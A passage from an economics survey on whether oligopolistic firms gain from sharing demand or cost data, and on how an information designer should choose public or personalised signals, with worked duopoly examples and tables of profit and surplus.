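| Common demand, identical products | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
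| Common demand, different products | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Independent costs, identical products | 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.44 | 2.22 |

With common demand, a firm is better off keeping its data private whatever its rival does. Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, proved that when the products are identical, the firms also lose if both reveal, unless their data are perfect. If each firm's own signal removes a share g of its uncertainty, it earns 4g/(2 + g)² with private data and 8g/(9(1 + g)) with pooled data. The first minus the second has the same sign as (1 − g)(1 + 2g), so pooling lowers profits unless g is 1, when the firms have nothing to tell each other.

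Pooling information gives each firm a better estimate of demand, but it also makes both firms expand at the same time because they act on the same information.

Firms with poor data would like to share with better-informed rivals, but the rivals would refuse. Clarke found that payments between firms rarely solve this problem. Pooling data never raises combined profit when there are three or more firms, and with two it does so only if one firm's signal removes more than 96% of its uncertainty and the other's removes more than 57%.

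An earlier paper by Novshek and Sonnenschein found that firms were indifferent to complete sharing. Clarke traced this result to a shortcut in which each firm assumes that its rivals received the same signal it did. That assumption is consistent with the rest of the model only if the signals contain no errors.

Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, let firms choose how completely to reveal their signals and found that revealing nothing is the only equilibrium. Li (1985), in *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing*, obtained the same result without assuming normal distributions. Li also showed that private and pooled data lead to similar outcomes when the industry has a lot of information in total, either because signals are accurate or because there are many firms.

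The formulas in Cumbul (2021), *Online Appendix A for "Acquisition, aggregation, and sharing of information"*, imply that pooling in the example raises total surplus (profits plus consumer surplus) by 5.8% with two firms but by only 1.6% with ten.

This convergence depends on constant unit costs. Vives (2007), in *Aggregation of information in simple market mechanisms*, studied a market with so many firms that none can affect the price. Suppose the price falls by one unit when average output rises by one, marginal cost rises at rate k, and each signal removes a share g of the uncertainty about demand. Average output then responds to demand by g/(k + g). When k is zero, the response is 1, as it would be with full information, because errors cancel out in the average and firms respond strongly enough to make up for their caution. When k = 1 and g = ½, the response is only ⅓, compared with ½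 under full information. But if the firms' uncertain circumstances are independent, there is no uncertainty about the market as a whole, and a large market does as well as if the firms had pooled their data.

### News about costs

When each firm knows only its own cost, revealing it is the better choice whatever the rival does, as the last row of the table shows. A low-cost firm that announces its cost leads its rival to cut output, and the firm gains more from this because it sells a lot. Announcing a high cost leads the rival to expand, but the firm loses less because it is producing little.

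Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, studied this case with linear demand and quantity competition, and let firms decide whether to join a trade association that shares cost data. Industry-wide exchange is the only outcome in the core, meaning the only one that no group of firms could improve on for themselves by making a separate arrangement.

Shapiro found that exchanging cost information raises profits and total surplus but lowers consumer surplus. Output shifts towards the firms with lower costs, which saves resources, and total output varies less. Consumers lose from the lower variation because their surplus is proportional to the square of total output, so they gain more from a rise in output than they lose from an equal fall.

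### What changes when firms set prices

*Duopoly Information Equilibrium* (Vives, 1984) compares quantity and price competition when two firms have private data about common demand. If the products are substitutes, each firm should always conceal its data under quantity competition and always reveal it under price competition. If the products are complements (such as printers and ink), both results reverse. Prices of substitutes are strategic complements, meaning that a firm wants to raise its price when its rival does, and sharing data helps the two prices move together.

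Suppose firm i's price is A − q_i − ½q_j and the firms set prices instead of quantities. The next table shows who gains by listing how totals change when both firms reveal their data. As before, demand signals remove half of the uncertainty, firms know their own costs exactly, and costs are independent across firms. The uncertain variable has variance 4 in every row.

| Competition and uncertainty | Total profits | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
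|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, common demand | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 1.12 → 1.19 |
| Quantities, own costs | 2.00 → 4.44 | 1.00 → 0.44 | 3.00 → 4.89 |
| Prices, common demand | 0.44 → 0.79 | 2.07 → 1.68 | 2.50 → 2.47 |
| Prices, own costs | 2.67 → 2.51 | 1.33 → 1.23 | 4.00 → 3.74 |

The quantity rows use identical products and the price rows use differentiated ones, so the changes within a row are meaningful but the levels in different rows are not comparable.

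When price-setting firms pool demand data, they raise their prices more when consumers most want to buy. Consumers lose, and total surplus can fall too. Pooling's one social benefit is removing pointless differences between the two firms' prices, which matters more when the products are close substitutes. In the example, pooling raises total surplus if a rival's output affects a firm's price more than about 0.7 times as much as the firm's own output does. Vives found that firms' decision to share can be socially optimal under price competition if the products are good substitutes. Under quantity competition with substitutes, their decision to conceal is never socially optimal.

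In the last row, everyone loses when firms exchange information. If a firm reveals that its cost is high, its rival raises its price and the firm gains customers, but at a time when it earns least on each sale. If the firm reveals that its cost is low, the rival cuts its price and the firm loses customers when it earns most on each sale.

Gal-Or (1986) showed that concealing costs is the dominant strategy for two price-setting firms. Raith (1996), in *Product Differentiation, Uncertainty and Price Coordination in Oligopoly*, argued that this could be reversed with many firms. Jin (2000), in *A Comment on "A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly"*, found an error in that argument and showed that concealment is dominant with any number of firms.

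### Which forces decide whether sharing pays

By the early 1990s, the literature seemed to contain a separate result for every combination of assumptions. Raith built a model with quadratic profits that includes almost all the earlier ones as special cases. It covers any number of firms, quantities or prices, demand or costs, and signals of any accuracy. Outside the case of price competition with uncertain costs, Raith found that two effects explain a firm's decision to reveal its data:

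- Rivals may learn more about their own returns. This makes the firms' actions more alike, which raises the revealing firm's profit with strategic complements and lowers it with strategic substitutes.
- Rivals may learn more about the revealing firm's return. This always raises its profit, because the rivals adjust in the direction that suits it.

When two firms choose quantities and face common demand, sharing information has conflicting effects, and the harm from similar actions outweighs the benefit. If the firms' costs are independent, a firm learns nothing about its own cost from information about its rival's, so sharing has only the favourable effect.

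Sharing information can make firms' choices less alike, contrary to the common view. In the cost example, the correlation between the two firms' outputs is zero if neither reveals its cost and −0.8 if both do. Wanting to know market conditions better also doesn't explain why firms share costs, because a firm that already knows its own cost learns nothing more about it from its rivals.

Raith's main correction concerns the contrast earlier writers had drawn between common demand, which firms conceal, and private costs, which they share. In most of the private-cost models, sharing remained profitable even when the correlation between costs was close to 1, and it seemed odd that such a small difference between the firms' costs should reverse the result. Raith pointed out that these models also assumed that each firm knew its own cost exactly, whereas the common-demand models gave firms noisy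 signals.

The two-firm example can separate the effects of these assumptions. Suppose the personal states θ_1 and θ_2 have a correlation of 0.99. If each firm knows its own state exactly, pooling raises their total profit from 0.89 to 0.92, but if each firm's signal has an error with variance 0.1, pooling lowers total profit from 0.86 to 0.85. The effect changes sign at an error variance of about 0.02, or 2% of the state's variance. Firms whose costs are almost identical may therefore want to share precise accounts but not rough forecasts. If the states are independent, pooling raises profits however large the errors are.

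With a common state, the firms may face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the middle row of the first table. Each earns 0.43 if both reveal and 0.40 if neither does, but each has a reason to conceal. A binding agreement to share information would solve this problem. Kirby (1988) showed that such agreements can also raise profits when products are identical but marginal costs rise steeply, since firms then compete less fiercely for extra sales.

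Raith found that in a symmetric industry of n firms with common demand, pooling information raises profits at every level of accuracy if a rival's output affects a firm's price less than 2/(n + 1) times as much as the firm's own output does. In the investment model's notation, the condition is β > −1/(n + 1). Miyashita and Ui's cutoff for full disclosure in a complete network is also −1/(n + 1).

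The match arises because pooling removes only part of the noise. Two firms' independent errors consist of a common part and a part with opposite signs, and pooling the signals removes only the second. If the signals are very accurate, pooling is therefore beneficial exactly when offsetting noise is not worth having, and this same condition determines the designer's cutoff. If the signals are less accurate, pooling can still be beneficial for slightly stronger substitutes, but with two firms it never is when β is below about −0.41.

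Firms may also share information in smaller groups. Currarini and Feri report that pairs of firms can gain from exchanging demand data even when their products are identical, provided that the errors in different firms' signals are correlated. The exchange helps the pair predict other firms' signals without giving those firms information that would make their outputs move more closely with the pair's.

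### Counting consumers

The firms' preferences are a poor guide to what a regulator should want. In the earlier example of two firms with identical products, consumer surplus is (q_1 + q_2)²/2. If both firms learn common demand exactly, total profit and consumer surplus are both 0.889. A designer who cares only about profits would use offsetting noise or inform just one firm, which raises total profit to 1.000 but lowers consumer surplus to 0.500. Total surplus falls from 1.778 to 1.500.

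No information structure does better than full disclosure for consumers or for total surplus. Let s be the standard deviation of total output, Q.

1. Adding the two obedience conditions gives Cov(A, Q) = Var(Q) + Var(q_1) + Var(q_2).
2. The last two variances add up to at least half of Var(Q), so Cov(A, Q) is at least 1.5s².
3. Since A has a standard deviation of 2, the covariance cannot exceed 2s. Therefore s is at most 4/3.
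4. Consumer surplus is s²/2, which is at most 0.889.
5. Total surplus is Cov(A, Q) − s²/2, which is at most 2s − s²/2. This rises with s over the possible range and reaches 1.778 at s = 4/3.

Full disclosure reaches both limits. Under the profit-maximising structure, total output varies too little for consumers, rising by only half a unit, instead of two thirds, when A rises by one.

If the uncertainty concerns independent costs, full disclosure no longer maximises total surplus. Total surplus is the covariance between the two outputs plus 1.5 times the sum of their variances, so the designer's off-diagonal weight is ⅓ of the diagonal weight, whereas the alignment condition requires ½. The table shows what a designer could achieve if the firms initially know nothing about either cost.

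| Information structure | Total profits | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm learns its own cost | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Full disclosure | 4.44 | 0.44 | 4.89 |
| Best for profits | 4.78 | 0.16 | 4.94 |
| Best for total surplus | 4.72 | 0.26 | 4.99 |

Full disclosure gives a total surplus only 2% below the maximum. The conflict between total surplus and consumer surplus is much larger. Telling each firm only its own cost gives consumers more than any other information structure, but it also gives the lowest total surplus in the table. Ganuza and Jansen note that the literature's answer to whether quantity-setting duopolists should be allowed to share cost data seems to be an unambiguous "no", partly because sharing hurts consumers. In this example, a regulator who gave equal weight to profits and consumer surplus would allow sharing.

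Real firms usually know something about their own costs, so an agency could not send them the mixed messages behind the last two rows. The practical choice is closer to the one between the first two rows.

### Does sharing help firms collude?

The models so far assume that firms still compete after sharing their data. Competition authorities worry that they will collude instead. Members of a cartel have to agree on the state of the market before they can agree on how much to produce, and better data also help them tell whether a member is cheating or demand has fallen. Clarke compared three outcomes for firms that face common demand. The results below are for two firms whose signals each remove half of their uncertainty.

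| What the firms do | Total profits | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep data private and compete | 0.64 | 0.48 | 1.12 |
| Pool data and compete | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| Pool data and act as a cartel | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Society does best if the firms share data and compete, but the firms gain from sharing only if they also collude. Clarke concluded that an industry-wide agreement to share data is prima facie evidence of collusion, and that banning such agreements may be the best available policy if authorities cannot otherwise prevent cartels.

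Raith's results considerably weaken the inference that firms agreeing to share information are colluding. Firms that don't collude also have a reason to share cost data when they choose quantities, demand data when they set the prices of substitutes, and demand data when they choose quantities of sufficiently different products. Clarke's conclusion applies to industries with similar products, common demand and noisy forecasts, so an authority would need to establish that an industry has these features before treating an agreement as suspicious.

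An information exchange can be harmful even without a cartel. If an association sent each firm its own demand forecast with offsetting noise added, total output would respond to demand as a single owner would want. The firms could therefore achieve a cartel's response to demand shocks without agreeing on quantities.

Garbled forecasts could not reproduce a cartel's main harm, however, because information does not change average output. Suppose A has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. A cartel would cut average total output from 13.3 to 10, reducing consumer surplus by 38.9, while garbled forecasts would reduce it by only 0.39. When demand is fairly stable, the risk that an exchange will lead to collusion therefore matters far more than the exchange's direct effects.

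These models also assume that firms commit in advance to what they will share and then tell the truth. Currarini and Feri explain that if firms decide after learning their costs, and can prove what they say, a low-cost firm will want to reveal its cost. Rivals then take silence as a sign of high costs, so eventually every firm reveals its own. If firms cannot prove their claims, each may want to exaggerate its efficiency. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) studies two firms in that position and finds conditions under which direct talk conveys no information. Even then, the firms can sometimes communicate through a third party, which gives trade associations a role beyond collecting figures.

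Prices can also reveal costs. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) studied firms that set prices twice. When a firm has a better initial forecast of its own cost, rivals can predict its later price more accurately from its early one. This makes the firms' later prices more closely correlated and lowers their later profits.

In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to strengthen competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year. They concluded that neither a business upturn nor a capacity shortage explained much of the rise. In their view, the published prices had helped the firms compete less intensely.

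This is a single episode without a randomised comparison, and the authority published past prices, not forecasts of demand or costs. The episode therefore supports the concern about collusion but does not test whether competing firms gain from sharing the kinds of data that Clarke, Vives and Shapiro studied.

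## How much depends on the designer's powers and on quadratic payoffs?

So far, the designer has known every player's state, sent each player a different message, and kept to the announced rule. The proofs also rely on normally distributed states and quadratic payoffs. Some of these assumptions matter far more than others. The result that full disclosure is almost never exactly best when states are private depends on several of them.

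### One message for everyone

Central banks and statistical offices usually have to tell everyone the same thing. Miyashita and Ui solve the designer's problem under this restriction for any quadratic aim. After a public message, the players' equilibrium actions are Q⁻¹ times their shared estimates of the states, where Q = I − βG as before. The designer's expected payoff is therefore tr(CT), where T is the covariance matrix of the estimates and C is a fixed matrix that depends on the payoffs. A public message can produce any T for which T and Z − T are both positive semidefinite, from zero (no disclosure) to Z (full disclosure).

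Each eigenvalue of Z^½CZ^½ belongs to one combination of the states, uncorrelated with the others, and equals the amount that publishing this combination adds to the designer's payoff. The designer should publish the combinations with positive eigenvalues and no others.

For utilitarian welfare, C is (Q⁻¹)ᵀQ⁻¹, apart from a factor of ½. For any vector x, xᵀCx is the squared length of Q⁻¹x, which is positive unless x is zero. All the eigenvalues are therefore positive, which agrees with the earlier finding that full disclosure is the best public signal. With two firms, the combinations are the shared news S and the news about differences D, and their eigenvalues are

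(1 + ρ)/(1 − β)² and (1 − ρ)/(1 + β)².

As ρ approaches 1, the second eigenvalue shrinks to zero but never becomes negative. When the firms share one state, only the first eigenvalue remains. Full disclosure is thus the best public policy whether states are common or private, and the optimal policies differ only if the designer can personalise signals. The welfare gains over full disclosure found earlier are therefore also the gains from personalising signals. At γ = ½, the gain is 1% for β = ½ and 29% for β = −½.

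Designers with other aims may want to publish only part of the information. Smolin and Yamashita study a platform that informs two price-setting firms about demand and cares about both profits and consumers. Suppose firm 1 sells ω_1 − a_1 + ½a_2 units when the firms charge prices a_1 and a_2, firm 2's demand is symmetric, production costs nothing, and the demand shocks ω_1 and ω_2 are independent with variance 1. The table applies Miyashita and Ui's rule to this example.

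| News published | Effect on total profits | Effect on consumer surplus | Publish if the weight on consumers is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two shocks | +0.44 | −0.56 | 0.44 |
| Difference between the shocks | +0.16 | −0.28 | 0.36 |

If the platform puts a weight of 0.4 on consumers and 0.6 on profits, it should publish the average and hide the difference. It could do about a fifth better with personalised messages, sending firm 1 a number proportional to ω_1 + 0.67ω_2 and firm 2 a number proportional to ω_2 + 0.67ω_1.

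Smolin and Yamashita prove that the best personalised rule is unique except at one particular weight on consumers, 0.44 in this example, where it can change abruptly. Just below that weight, each firm raises its price by 0.67 when the average shock rises by one unit. Just above it, the platform should reveal nothing, so prices stop responding to demand. The platform gains almost nothing from the switch, but the firms lose 0.44 and consumers gain 0.56. Smolin and Yamashita warn that algorithms that recommend prices could destabilise markets in this way, since their objectives can shift quickly.

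### Informing only part of a large population

When a population is so large that no player affects the total, the designer can choose any share of players to inform. *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* works out the best share for a designer who maximises

u × (covariance between two players' actions) + v × (variance of an action) + w × (covariance of an action with the state).

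The state has mean zero and variance 1, and r is again the effect of the average action on a player's return. If the designer tells a share m of the players everything and the rest nothing, informed players choose θ/(1 − rm) and the others choose zero. The designer's payoff is then

(Am − Bm²)/(1 − rm)², where A = v + w and B = rw − u.

A measures what the first informed players contribute, and B measures how quickly that contribution falls as more players act on the same news.

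| Best share to inform | Condition |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A ≤ 0 and A ≤ B |
| A/(2B − rA) | A > 0 and B > (1 + r)A/2 |
| Everybody | B ≤ A and B ≤ (1 + r)A/2 |

No other signals do better than informing the best share, whatever the distribution of the state. For utilitarian welfare, A is ½ and B is zero, so full disclosure is best down to the earlier cutoff of r = −1, and below that the best share is −1/r. A designer limited to public messages can only choose between informing everyone and informing no one, and so loses 11% of the achievable welfare when r = −2 and 44% when r = −5.

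The same formula covers a designer who wants people to disagree. If people try to predict θ, then r = 0, and a designer who values variance as much as they dislike covariance has A = B = 1, so the best share is one half. Smolin and Yamashita prove the corresponding result for any even number of people and suggest that segregated news audiences can polarise opinion even if everyone reasons correctly.

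According to the paper, full disclosure in a Cournot market may fail to maximise total surplus if the price falls steeply enough with output. This result depends on measuring consumer surplus as the square of total output. With linear demand, the usual measure is half the slope of the demand curve times that square. Under the usual measure, full disclosure maximises total surplus at any slope, as in the earlier example of two firms with common demand. Partial disclosure is then best only if profits get more than two thirds of the weight and demand is steep enough. With a slope of 4, for example, the designer should inform a quarter of the firms if only profits count, and half if profits get 80% of the weight.

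These results on targeted disclosure assume a shared state and do not carry over to private states. When r = −2 and each player's state is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each with variance ½, informing everyone gives an average payoff of 0.278, more than informing any smaller share. But the payoff rises to 0.299 if each player receives a single number that gives their individual part about five times the weight of the shared part. Players then react less to the shared news that causes the crowding and slightly more to their own news.

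### Optimality without normal states or quadratic payoffs

Smolin and Yamashita's main contribution is a way to prove that a rule is optimal in a much wider class of games. They assume only that each player's payoff is smooth and curves downward in that player's own action. A player then obeys a recommendation if the expected marginal payoff, the gain from a slightly higher action, is zero. The proof generalises the earlier ceiling on welfare. When players obey, player i's marginal payoff times any function λ_i of that player's action has an expected value of zero, so subtracting these products from the designer's payoff doesn't change its expected value. Maximising the resulting expression in each state then gives the ceiling.

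A rule is optimal if it leads the players to actions that reach the maximum in every state. Smolin and Yamashita describe the ceiling as the outcome of a contract between an imaginary principal and agent. The agent sees the state and controls everyone's actions, while the principal sets the functions λ_i to keep the agent's payoff as low as possible. In the quadratic model, making each λ_i a straight-line function of the action is enough, and this gives the ceiling used earlier.

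The imaginary agent chooses separately in each state, so the probabilities of the states do not affect its choices. If this method proves that full disclosure is optimal for one distribution of the state, then full disclosure is optimal for every distribution over the same possible states. Targeted disclosure of a common state stays optimal under any distribution for the same reason.

Smolin and Yamashita's investor example, in which informing exactly one investor is best, has the same structure as the earlier Cournot market with β = −½. When one investor is informed, total investment responds to the project's quality exactly as a single owner would want. This holds for any distribution of quality, but the argument uses quadratic payoffs and a shared state.

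For private states, normality matters more. Miyashita and Ui show that the value of the semidefinite programme remains an upper limit on welfare when the states are not normal, because obedience and the limits on covariances still hold. Both this upper limit and the welfare from full disclosure depend only on the variances and correlations of the states. With two independent states and β = ¼, for instance, no rule can beat full disclosure by more than 4.2%, whatever their distributions.

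Miyashita and Ui leave open whether a designer can always reach the upper limit with a finite number of players. A simple example shows that this is sometimes impossible. Let each of two firms' states be either 1 or −1, with β = ¼. The best message for normal states, θ_1 + 0.42θ_2, now takes four different values, so it reveals both states to firm 1. In fact, full disclosure is exactly optimal here:

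- No firm ever invests more than 4/3. A firm's return is at most 1 plus a quarter of its rival's highest investment, so the highest investment either firm could make is 1/(1 − ¼).
- Obedience makes the expected value of σ_i(θ_i + ¼σ_j − σ_i) zero for each firm. Adding 1.6 times these two terms to σ_1² + σ_2² therefore leaves the expected total unchanged.
- If investments must lie between −4/3 and 4/3, the resulting expression is largest at the full-disclosure investments in every state. These are 4/3 for both firms when both states are 1, and 0.8 and −0.8 when the states are 1 and −1.

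The argument holds for any correlation between the states, and a similar one works for any β between −⅓ and ⅓. With complements, the designer wants both firms to overinvest when both have good news. The firms will overinvest only if the same message could also mean that investing pays even more. The designer can always mix in such a case when the states are normally distributed, but not when they take two values, because no case is better than two good states. The theorem that full disclosure is never exactly best with interacting players and private states therefore depends on the distribution of the states.

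If payoffs are not quadratic, welfare may depend on more than variances and covariances, so the semidefinite programme no longer gives an upper limit. Smolin and Yamashita's method still applies, but it requires finding suitable functions λ_i for each game.

In an online appendix to the July 2025 version of their paper, Smolin and Yamashita solve one such game. A retailer and a consumer each choose how intensively to search on a new application, from 0 to 1. Searching benefits them only if the application is good, and benefits them more if the other side searches too. The cost of searching rises linearly up to an intensity of ¾ and more steeply after that. The designer wants as much searching as possible.

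Suppose the application is good with probability 0.36. If the designer reveals nothing, neither side searches. If the designer reveals the truth, both sides search at full intensity when the application is good, and expected total activity is 0.72. The best policy is a public recommendation to search. The designer always issues it when the application is good and issues it 44% of the time when the application is bad. After hearing it, both sides put the chance of a good application at 56%, which is just enough for them to search at intensity ¾. Expected total activity rises to 0.96, and no private signals can do better.

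In this game, personalised signals have no advantage, even though the players affect each other strongly. But the designer maximises activity, not the players' welfare. The result also assumes that players settle on the equilibrium the designer prefers. Neither side gains from searching alone, so both could ignore the recommendation and stay out. The quadratic model avoids this problem because each information structure has only one equilibrium.

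### When only the players know their own states

A statistical office can measure demand with its own survey, but a firm usually knows its own costs better than anyone else. This changes the designer's problem even if firms don't have to report what they know. If firm 1 knows θ_1, it can subtract θ_1 from the message θ_1 + 0.42θ_2 and work out θ_2, so mixing the states no longer hides θ_2 from firm 1.

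For two firms with independent states, full disclosure then becomes exactly optimal again. Firm 1's investment can be written as aθ_1 + bθ_2 plus noise. Because firm 1 knows its own state, its investment must satisfy a = 1 + βb. Obedience then limits the variance of the noise to b(βa − b)/(1 − β). When β is positive, this limit is nonnegative only if b lies between zero and βa, the value b takes under full disclosure. Welfare rises with b over this range, even after counting the noise, so the designer should reveal everything. The same argument holds for substitutes with the signs reversed.

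A designer who can't observe the states has to ask for them. The rule must then satisfy a truth-telling condition for every true state θ_i, every false report, and every way d of using the recommendation that follows:

E[u_i(σ_i, σ_−i, θ_i) | θ_i] ≥ E[u_i(d(σ_i′), σ_−i′, θ_i) | θ_i],

where the primes mark the recommendations that players receive after the false report. The condition rules out a combined deviation, in which a player first lies and then also disobeys.

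Full disclosure fails this test. If the designer passes on all reports, overstating θ_1 by one unit changes firm 2's investment by β/(1 − β²) and raises firm 1's return by β²/(1 − β²). Firm 1's return rises for both complements and substitutes, because the exaggeration leads firm 2 to invest more if investments are complements and less if they are substitutes. Any firm that plans to invest a positive amount will therefore exaggerate.

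If the designer uses only rules in which the reports and recommendations are jointly normal, a firm's report can change its rival's expected investment but not how precisely the firm can predict that investment. The firm would misreport to shift the expected investment in its own favour, so truthful reporting requires that reports have no effect on it. Neither firm's investment can then depend on the other's state. Each firm i invests θ_i, and the designer gains nothing by asking for reports.

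| What the firms and designer know | Welfare if β = ¼ | Welfare if β = ½ | Welfare if β = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer knows both states, firms know nothing | 1.26 | 2.39 | 8.61 |
| Designer knows both states, each firm knows its own | 1.21 | 2.22 | 8.16 |
| Each firm knows its own, designer must ask (normal rules) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The values are the same for substitutes of equal strength. Welfare falls by 4–7% if the designer cannot mix the two states. If the designer also cannot check the firms' reports, the remaining welfare falls by 17% when β = ¼ and by 88% when β = ¾.

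The last row may overstate the loss, because other rules could do better. A designer could, for example, give less precise information about the rival to firms that report good news, to discourage exaggeration. Audits or payments might also keep firms honest. Smolin and Yamashita expect their approach to extend to eliciting information, but they do not work out that extension. The studies of trade associations described earlier avoided the problem by assuming truthful reports.

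### Misjudged payoffs

The best personalised rule also requires the designer to know β. Suppose two firms with independent states start with no information, and the designer sends them the messages that would be best if β were ¼. The firms know the true β and respond to it.

| True β | Welfare with messages designed for β = ¼ | Welfare under full disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.61 | 1.21 | −50% |
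| 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | −15% |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.21 | +4% |
| 0.5 | 2.07 | 2.22 | −7% |

These messages beat full disclosure only if the true β is between about 0.16 and 0.42. A designer who isn't sure whether the firms' investments are complements or substitutes would risk losing half the welfare for a 4% gain.

Public disclosure is much less sensitive to such mistakes. For utilitarian welfare in the investment model, publishing everything is the best public policy for every β, network and correlation, so the designer doesn't need to know any of them. For other aims, Miyashita and Ui show that the number of combinations of the states worth publishing is between p − n and p, where p is the number of positive eigenvalues of the designer's objective and n is the number of players. These bounds hold whatever the players' payoffs.

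### Players who pass signals on

Personalised signals lose their effect if players share them. When the designer maximises utilitarian welfare, the players' recommendations together always reveal the state, so if everyone pools them, the result is full disclosure. Two firms would only need to tell each other their recommendations truthfully once for this to happen.

In a large population, players may share signals with only a few others. *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* compares two rules that are equally good if players don't communicate. One fully informs a fixed fraction of players, and the other gives every player a signal with independent noise. The paper argues that the noisy signals withstand leaks better, because an uninformed player can learn everything from one informed neighbour, whereas removing all the noise would take infinitely many signals.

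The next table shows the difference for r = −2 and a shared state with variance 1. Players form groups at random, pool their signals within the group, and know that everyone else does the same.

| Size of sharing groups | Average payoff, noisy signals for all | Average payoff, half the players informed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.0612 | 0.0600 |
| 4 | 0.0592 | 0.0567 |
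| Whole population | 0.0556 | 0.0556 |

Leaks reduce the payoff less when signals are noisy, but small leaks have little effect under either rule. A designer who expects leaks can also adjust for them. If players will share in pairs, doubling the variance of the noise or informing only 29% of players restores the original payoff.

### The need to commit

Even a benevolent designer has a reason to lie once it knows the states. With two firms, β = ¼ and both states equal to 1, fully informed firms would invest 1.33 each, but total payoff would be highest if each invested 2. If the firms trusted the designer, it could get them to invest 2 by announcing that both states were 1.5. Firms that understood this temptation would discount the announcement, and it would no longer convey the truth. The calculation is the same whether the firms share one state or have separate states that happen to be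 equal.

Publishing the underlying data can solve this problem for full disclosure, because anyone can check the announcement against the data. This doesn't work for a mixed message such as θ_1 + 0.42θ_2, because a firm would have to see both states to check it, and would then behave as it does under full disclosure. The designer would need an outside auditor to confirm that the messages follow the announced rule without showing the firms the data.
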